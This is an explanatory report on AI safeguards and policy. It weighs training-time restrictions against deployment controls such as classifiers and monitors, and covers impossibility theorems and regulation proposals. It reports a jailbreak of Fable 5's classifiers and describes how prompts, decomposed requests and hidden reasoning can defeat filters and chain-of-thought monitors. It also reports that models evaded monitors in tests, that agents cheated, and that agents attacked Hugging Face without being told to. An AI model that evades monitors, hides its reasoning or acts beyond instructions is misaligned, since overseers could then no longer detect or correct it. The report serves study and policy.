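A zero in this table does not rule out a large number of working attacks. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 at random would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. FAR.AI's collection allows more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000. The researchers also left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies. They present their results as a floor and warn that a model that passes may still be insecure.

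The researchers also didn't switch individual safeguards off to see which ones mattered, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from classifiers and how much from better refusal training. Their recommendations favour classifiers as the explanation. They want developers to add separate checks on requests, the model's reasoning and its answers, so that one check can catch what another misses.

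For a determined attacker, the easiest model to break matters more than the average one. Whether restrictions are applied at deployment or at source, someone who can't get help from Fable 5 can try Gemini or Grok, provided those models are capable enough for the task.

### From the directive of 12 June to the return of service

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and quoted a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent it. The government used its export-control powers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time the US had used them for such a purpose.

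Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government cited national security but gave no details in the letter, and outsiders know its concern mainly from Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the government learned of their report, it apparently feared that the safeguards preventing the public from using Mythos-level hacking capabilities could fail.

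Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) rejected that reading. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It argued that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over such findings would essentially halt all new releases. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

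Later tests supported Anthropic on the main technical point. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The government's worry was still reasonable when it acted. Anthropic had told the public that this model was safe to release because of its strong safeguards. Within three days, officials knew of a way to bypass one of them, but they could not yet be sure how extensive the bypass was.

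Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

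### How serious is a jailbreak?

Much of this dispute was about what counts as a failure. The government had treated a bypass as grounds for withdrawing the model. Anthropic thought this one showed only that its safety margin was working, because the user had bypassed the classifiers only for requests that were probably harmless and blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to give companies and governments a shared vocabulary. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Assessors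 can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

The draft illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have received a high score, but one that revealed it today would get zero because every security scanner already detects it.

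This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds. But like Moonshot's rule for publishing weights, it becomes a looser standard as other companies' models improve. A company also has an interest in a scale that rates most bypasses of its product as minor, which is a reason for governments and outside researchers to help set the levels.

### What these controls can do that training cannot

Deployment controls can allow a question from one user and block the same question from another. Data filtering can do this only with a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects. With classifiers, Anthropic can serve every combination from one set of weights by changing which checks apply to each account. Removable modules may allow something similar but are still experimental.

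An operator can also change these controls after release, which matters because nobody can foresee every attack. Anthropic answered the Amazon report in under three weeks without retraining the main model. It has also loosened safeguards that were too strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. A developer that had filtered too much biology out of its training data could not have fixed the error so quickly. If all other controls fail, the operator can switch a model off within hours, as happened on 12 June.

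Deployment controls also leave useful knowledge in the model. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. The model's ability to predict the properties of viral shells is hard to leave out of training, but Anthropic can put it behind a check. The public got little of this benefit at first because the early biology classifiers were about as blunt as a broad data filter, but Anthropic could loosen the classifiers, unlike a data filter.

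Deployment controls can make up for weaknesses in training. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions placed before each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But a business that builds its own product on the model writes its own instructions and may leave out the safety instructions.

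### What the controls depend on

These controls depend on the weights staying secret, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers, the fallback or the data retention.

Keeping one company's weights secret also matters less once a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Anthropic limited unrestricted use of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro before the end of the year, and it roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. So for this kind of attack, Anthropic's controls delayed general access to that level of capability by months. AISI had already found that the gap between open and closed models had been narrowing since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year.

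Those months were still useful because Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable, which was why the partners got it first.

The operator also has to keep the controls on, even though they annoy customers, cost money to run and send some business to competitors with looser rules. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. A company that was short of money or didn't believe in the danger could skip that work, and the FAR.AI results suggest that some large companies have done much less of it. Trained restrictions are less exposed to this pressure because undoing them takes deliberate effort, whereas an operator can turn off a classifier by changing a setting.

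Trusted access has a similar weak point in its vetting. An approved user could misuse the model or lose control of their account, and each organisation Anthropic adds makes this more likely. A small programme is safer, but it leaves most defenders with the restricted model.

Lastly, the classifiers have to keep up with attackers' changing methods and with new kinds of harm that the models they guard become capable of. Anthropic once blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It stopped trusting that approach when its models became better at practical scientific work, because a well-funded group might benefit from research help that never mentions a weapon. A classifier small enough to run on every request may also fail to understand something that the larger model it guards understands easily.

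### Watching a system that might misbehave

Nearly all of these safeguards target dangerous users. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low, about the same as Opus 4.8's, and expected the same of Fable 5 because it used the same underlying model. A classifier that blocks requests for malware does little to stop an agent from getting round a restriction, without being told to, during a harmless task.

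Developers use monitors to watch what an agent does. A monitor is typically a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes, and can stop the agent or call a person. Many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, because whether an action is innocent can depend on the plan behind it. The written reasoning may reveal that plan before any harm occurs. The agent incidents of 2026 made such monitoring more urgent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight becomes more important for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

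Monitoring written reasoning works only if a model needs to write its reasoning down and doesn't tailor it for the monitor. In March 2026 the second condition seemed fairly likely to hold. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what appeared in their written reasoning.

By December both conditions had weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for AISI before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* reports that many of the properties that make the models possible to monitor were declining, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and were better at leaving information out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, they also more often evaded a monitor that saw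 only their actions. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own. Researchers asked the models to do these things, so the results don't establish how often models would do them unprompted.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They found that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models become more intelligent.

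Monitoring is a deployment control, but its success partly depends on choices made at source. To keep it working, a developer could avoid designs that let a model do more of its thinking unseen and training methods that teach it to manage its visible reasoning. These restrictions at source would be hard to sustain, because Wang and colleagues link the loss of the ability to monitor models' reasoning partly to better pretraining, which every developer is trying to achieve.

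The obvious alternative is to confine agents more tightly, as companies did after the summer's incidents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what agents can do, and that nobody can contain behavior they can't detect. A sandbox's effectiveness also depends on how well it is built. Since customers pay for agents that can use their email, code and company systems, an operator can't isolate an agent completely and still sell its services.

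### Restricting a discovery after the fact

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to control an ability that had already produced results. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

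The companies had promptly told the US government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

It is hard to see what the companies could have left out of training to prevent this. Finding a weakness in a cryptographic system takes mathematical skill, which developers teach their models for many other reasons. Leaving out that skill would also have left defenders unaware of flaws that someone else could find. The companies say they test for such abilities before release so that defenders have time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries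 from making similar discoveries.

But their safeguards cover only their own models, and the companies point out that laboratories outside America are doing this research too. The lasting remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do this in their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and they support the government's call for everyone else to speed up too. Until an organisation replaces its vulnerable cryptography, its protection depends partly on how long the findings stay secret and how long another laboratory's model takes to reproduce them.

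## Do impossibility theorems rule out either approach?

Better engineering might fix the failures described so far. Some researchers have tried to prove that certain safeguards can never fully work, however good the engineering. Their theorems rule out perfect guarantees from several kinds of training and deployment control, but they don't show that either approach fails too often to be useful.

An impossibility theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, every method gets at least one case wrong. It doesn't establish how common such cases are, so it is consistent with both a checker that is wrong about one program in a billion and a checker that is wrong half the time. If a real system violates any of the assumptions, the theorem doesn't apply to that system.

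### Predicting whether a program will do harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider whether people could check a superintelligent AI's program before letting it act. They define containment as blocking the program whenever it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. They use a result about the halting problem to prove that no checker can do this for every program.

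The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running it gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect predictor. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong for that program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

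Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for any program, whether running it would harm humans.
2. Take any program that runs in isolation, so that it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program that runs the isolated program to its end and then does something harmful.
4. The second program does harm only if the isolated program stops, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
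5. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether the isolated program stops. No method can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which the forbidden act is opening a safe. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps showed no sign of danger, but certifying the program as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

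Alfonseca and colleagues apply their proof to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, so that checking it means checking all programs. They accept that an approximate checker could have an error rate as small as anyone likes, but not zero. They also point out that people use smartphones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they think such confidence would be less clearly justified with a superintelligence. Publicity for the paper was less careful. The Max Planck Society titled its piece *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

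The theorem does not rule out a checker that is too cautious. A checker that blocks every program is safe but useless, and many checkers fall between that one and a perfect one. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can work if it has a list it can check programs against, containing every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. One such checker, the eBPF verifier, admits extensions to an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

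An operator can also avoid having to predict what a program will do by intercepting a forbidden action when the program attempts it, as a sandbox does. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Interception works best for actions that software can recognise, such as opening a particular file, and harming humans is much harder to recognise.

### Systems built to be checkable

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that engineers don't need to check every possible program, only the one they have built. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people have still proved Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that such an AI could still be hard to predict in practice,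 because complex programs have unintended consequences.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They propose starting with components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The finished system then has the property by construction, although no method could detect it in an arbitrary program. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture rather than be imposed afterwards. This is an argument for restriction at source, but for a kind that the makers of leading language models don't yet practise. Those models get their behaviour from learned weights, which nobody has proved safe.

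An ordinary neural network avoids the halting problem because it performs a fixed amount of calculation on an input of fixed size, so it always stops. Someone could in principle test it on every input, but an input of L bits would require 2^L tests. For 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters, that is more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise finds that safety can be decidable for a fixed, finite system and still take too much computing to establish.

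Agents are closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume, because an agent can write programs and run them. Its operator could set a time limit on each program. Pérez-Acle shows that every rule about behaviour within that limit is then checkable, but that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Checking those programs takes about as long as running them in a sandbox.

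Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding design, in which a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a safe one. This guarantees that the system's final outputs always pass the check. Writing a judge that captures what people want is difficult, though, and the theorem doesn't show how to do it. The design is also hard to tell apart from an output filter, so a developer could get the same guarantee from a deployment control.

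### How context can overcome trained behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a conclusion that counts against one kind of restriction at source. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. This is a mathematical description, and the model needn't contain two separate parts. The idea is that the training data came from many sources, some of them bad, and the model can imitate any of them. Before anyone gives it a prompt, the model assigns a piece of text this probability:

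P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Here α is the starting weight of the bad source. Safety training makes α small.

The text already in the conversation affects which source the model imitates next. The bad source contributes α × P_bad(text) to the total probability of that text, and the good source contributes (1 − α) × P_good(text). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the model continues as the bad source would:

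odds of bad source = α ÷ (1 − α) × P_bad(text) ÷ P_good(text)

Text that is more typical of the bad source raises the odds, and text more typical of the good source lowers them. Suppose α is one in a million, and each new sentence is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by e, so after n sentences they are about eⁿ ÷ 1,000,000. They are even when eⁿ reaches a million:

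n = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8

So it takes about 14 sentences to reach even odds, and after 20 the odds are about 485 to 1 in favour of the bad source.

If more safety training cut the starting weight α from one in a million to one in a trillion, it would only double the number of sentences needed to reach even odds, from 14 to 28. The theorem holds for any α above zero, so some prompt can always make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source does. The length of that prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

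Wolf and colleagues tested this on a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It began behaving badly after about three sentences, because each sentence was much stronger evidence than in the example above. They estimated that, on a logarithmic scale, each sentence was about five times as strong as evidence as it was in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. They had to use specially trained models as stand-ins for the two sources, since nobody can extract the real ones.

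Several things make the result less severe in practice. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so a user has to supply more text to outweigh them. Standing instructions from the operator have a similar effect, and limiting prompt length could keep a well-trained model behaving well. The theorem also covers only the model itself, and a separate classifier might detect text that repeatedly adds evidence for the bad source.

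### What happens if the weight is zero

The argument fails if α is exactly zero, because the odds then start at zero and multiplying them by any amount of evidence leaves them there. Refusal training only makes α smaller. Removal at source aims to make it zero, since a model that never learned a behaviour has no bad source for a prompt to bring out.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, make the same distinction between reweighting and deletion. Training that only changes the probabilities of a model's outputs leaves every earlier output possible, so it can't substitute for deletion. When they added filters to a range of models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computing power, the rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the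 remaining answers may have been harmless text that contained those words.

A developer is unlikely to reach exactly zero, because data filters miss some text and a tendency such as deceitfulness may not come from a few documents that can be removed. The mixture also doesn't cover the case where a user puts the missing knowledge in the prompt, because that gives the model a new source instead of shifting weight to an existing one.

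### Harm assembled from harmless parts

Deployment controls have their own theoretical limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that judges each answer by itself, and assumes that a user can make separate requests and knows how to combine the answers. Harmful software, for example, may consist largely of functions that honest programs also use. If every part is permissible, the filter can approve every answer and the user still ends up with something it was meant to prevent.

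A stricter filter turns away many honest users. In an invented example, a harmful project needs five parts, and 999 out of 1,000 requests for each part come from people with honest uses for it. Blocking one part would stop the project, but the filter would refuse 999 honest requests for every malicious one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filters can't guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness, for instance by allowing only answers approved in advance.

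Refusal training has the same weakness if the model decides on each request separately. Data filtering could avoid this weakness only by removing the harmless parts too, which for software would mean removing much of ordinary programming.

Glukhov and colleagues still recommend deployment controls. They say developers should treat the matter as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, as other industries do with systems they can't make perfectly secure. Anthropic's 30-day traffic record is one such control. Such monitoring works only if the operator can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies on users whose accounts nobody could link. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. Identity checks may therefore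 matter as much as the quality of the filter.

### Judgement outside the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that an operator who leaves a powerful model as it is can't rely on filters around it for all the judgement. They prove separate results for filters on prompts and filters on answers.

The impossibility result for prompts applies to filters that have no access to the model's internals and run much faster than the model. It also depends on a cryptographic assumption, that some problems take a certain amount of time to solve however many computers work on them. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones. A stricter filter wouldn't help with such a model, because it would block the innocent prompts as often as the harmful ones.

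When the filter checks answers, the result holds even if it has more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues assume that neither the filter nor the model can look up how harmful an answer is. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Under this assumption, for any model there could be another, about as fast, that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the original model's.

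Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so the judgement has to be part of the model. They apply this to Scientist AI, the goal-free system that Bengio and colleagues propose as a guardrail for agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that the two systems would have different faults, so a dangerous action would have to get past both.

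The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any company's model is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their prompt result is contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) omits these conditions. Goldwasser, Kreuter and colleagues include one of them in the abstract of another version of the paper, where they say that the barrier to filtering prompts arises when filters have less computing power than the model.

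That condition is realistic, since a company can't afford to run a second frontier model on every request. It is less realistic to expect a developer's own model to respond to prompts that no filter can recognise, unless someone built or trained it to. The theorems are therefore more worrying for a model that its operator doesn't trust than for an ordinary model facing malicious users. They don't cover filters that read the model's internal activity. The strong test results for Fable 5's safeguards are consistent with the theorems, which don't predict how often a real filter will fail.

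### The four arguments compared

| Argument | What it assumes | What it counts against | Main replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | The AI can run any program, and the checker must never be wrong | Predicting harm before a system acts, whether the developer or the operator does the checking | Build systems that people can check, block actions as they happen, or accept a small error rate |
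| Wolf and colleagues | Bad behaviour keeps some weight, and a user can supply enough text that favours it | Refusal training and other trained behaviour (source) | Remove the behaviour completely, limit prompts, or add a separate classifier |
| Glukhov and colleagues | The filter judges each answer alone, and the user can combine answers | Filters on single answers (deployment), and refusals of single requests (source) | Judge requests together and control who has access |
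| Ball and colleagues | The filter is outside the model and can't break cryptography; for prompts, it is also much faster than the model | Relying on outside filters alone (deployment) | The models in the proofs are contrived, and filters could read a model's internals |

A theorem against one approach is not evidence that the other works. Ball and colleagues want judgement inside the model, but Wolf and colleagues show that judgement instilled by ordinary safety training can fail. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites results like these to argue that alignment has no general solution, though it allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Engineers in other fields routinely rely on such conditions. A developer could do the same for a system with a limited job, but it's harder for a general-purpose agent.

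How much the theorems matter in practice also depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat the safeguard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle then wrote programs designed to defeat particular checkers. A checker that ran each program for the whole time limit was always right, but all seven faster checkers failed every time. These programs are far simpler than an AI agent, but the difference between random and adversarial cases probably applies to agents too. A safeguard that catches nearly all accidental harm may still fail against a skilled attacker, or against a misaligned system that has learned how its overseers check it.

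Pérez-Acle concludes that rules requiring an AI agent to do something are easier to enforce than rules forbidding it, provided that the developer builds the agent to follow them and the operator checks the record before letting the agent continue. This is because a record can confirm that the agent did something required, such as publishing a signed statement before it acted, but no finite record can confirm that it will never do something forbidden.

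## Should the law restrict how models are built or how they are used?

A developer that chooses to filter its data or run safety classifiers can stop at any time, but a law can hold every developer in a country to the same rules. Lawmakers can regulate how companies build models, how people use them, or both. Rules on use work well for harms that a court can trace to someone and remedy afterwards. They are much weaker against anonymous attackers, irreversible harm and systems that act by themselves, which is why some politicians and researchers want legal limits on how models are built. The strictest of those limits were still proposals in early December 2026.

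### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it rarely makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe on its own, because harm depends on the context, which the model often has no information about. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which is never part of the model's input. The model could therefore rule out writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

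Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context separately. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false posts did.

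They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links, for example, work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They accept a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Their claim is mostly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking.

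The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting. O'Keefe argued that where to act should be decided carefully in each case, and that blanket statements against safeguards in the model or outside it don't help.

Later experiments support O'Keefe on misuse. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, which left the models with less information about dangerous biology to give any user. This made them less useful to an attacker without training them to recognise one.

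The evidence on misalignment is more mixed. In Vaid's experiments, whether agents cheated depended heavily on what they had seen their teammates do. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although their essay is about misuse. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so the model mattered too.

### The same request from two people

Suppose that a gene therapy researcher and a would-be attacker ask a model, in identical words, how changing a virus's protein shell would affect which cells it enters. The model has no basis for treating them differently. Asking for a reason doesn't help much, because the attacker can claim to be a researcher. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes this criticism of safety systems that infer context from the request. It proposes checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as membership of an institution.

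Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the model can't judge this request. It doesn't follow that the developer should let the model answer it. Withholding the answer from everyone is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Refusing every request of a given kind does more good than harm only if pH > (1 − p)B, where p is the share of requesters who are malicious, H is the average harm from answering one of them, and B is the average benefit from answering an honest person. If one in 1,000 requests for a work email comes from a criminal, the average criminal's email must do more than 999 times as much harm as an honest one does good. That is unlikely when scanners catch most phishing. If one in 10,000 questions about viral shells comes from an attacker, the harm must be more than 9,999 times the benefit. The expected harm from even a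 small chance of contributing to a pandemic could easily exceed that.

H covers only the harm that the answer adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. This risk is close to zero if the attacker could find the same answer in a textbook. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk in the making of intimate images without consent. The first judgement is now weak evidence about hacking, because Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out some simulated attacks on company networks from start to finish.

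Vetting users changes the proportion who are malicious. If only one in a million vetted researchers is malicious, the harm that one could do has to be about a million times the benefit to a legitimate researcher before refusing them all is the better policy. The operator may therefore reasonably answer vetted researchers and refuse everyone else. A developer that publishes its weights can't make that distinction, so it has to choose one policy for everyone who might download the model.

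### The case for regulating use

The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial stake in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes attacking someone with a hammer but has no separate rules on how to make hammers. On this view, fraud law already covers fraud committed with AI, and rules about the mathematics inside a model would burden small developers without protecting customers.

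Some harms arise only when somebody uses a system in a particular way. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for lawmakers, gives the example of companies that use AI to charge different customers different prices for the same product. This can harm people's privacy and finances, but the same software could also forecast demand for umbrellas. A rule on pricing can forbid the harmful use and still allow the forecasting.

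Use also reveals things that nobody can test in advance. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objects to certifying a model before release because regulators would have to anticipate every tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. The article recommends continuously evaluating systems in real use, modelled on how governments regulate driving and medicine.

There is also a political argument against restricting development. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that such rules could concentrate power so severely that they would destroy society, perhaps irreversibly. This objection is stronger against licences, which leave powerful models in a few approved hands, than against a ban that applies to everyone.

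American states already lean towards regulating use. The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed state AI bills and found that most did not regulate how developers build systems.

### Where rules on use fall short

A rule on use deters people only if they expect to get caught. If the police can trace one attack in 50, a fine has to exceed 50 times the attacker's gain to make the attack unprofitable on average. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with its developer, which makes tracing harder. A fine also does little to deter an attacker who is in another country or doesn't expect to survive.

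Punishment and compensation also come after the harm. A court can make a fraudster repay a victim, but it can't reverse an epidemic.

Rules on use also depend on a person directing the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, so no user had broken a rule that a court could enforce. The company was testing the agents internally, so even a strict rule for customers would not have applied. A government could make the company liable for what its agents do, but that would be a rule for the developer rather than for users.

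Jeremie Harris, who works on AI security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some of the most extreme risks come from the model itself (testimony recorded by openparliament.ca). Harris compared regulating each use of a system such as ChatGPT to a losing game of whac-a-mole, because nobody can list every use.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that regulating use means checking what everybody does and ends in "universal surveillance", whereas a rule on the technology places demands only on the developer. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes this argument and calls it a serious misunderstanding. Mowshowitz's objection seems too broad for ordinary criminal law, since the police investigate a fraud after someone reports it and don't watch every email. It is more convincing for catastrophic misuse, where the authorities would have to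 find attackers before they act.

A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. According to the proposal, rules on models and rules on uses may both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. Under a law that covers companies, a regulator could examine how a developer trains, tests and secures all its models, including those it never releases. Such a law would still not cover a small group that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

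### A ban based on what a system can do

The most sweeping American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

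The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before deploying it publicly.

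The bill also bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by getting round restrictions, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. The bill aims to stop development before a superintelligence exists, because nobody may be able to control one afterwards. The sponsors see the July incident as a warning. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites messages the agents exchanged, including "We should obey collective".

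Current models already have some of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's own sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Under that wording, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro might possess a banned system.

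"Deceive humans" is especially broad if it refers to an ability, because any model that can write a persuasive story can also write a persuasive lie. Even a model trained to be honest would still be able to deceive. A narrower trait, such as a tendency to deceive operators during ordinary work, would be closer to the danger but harder to test for, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

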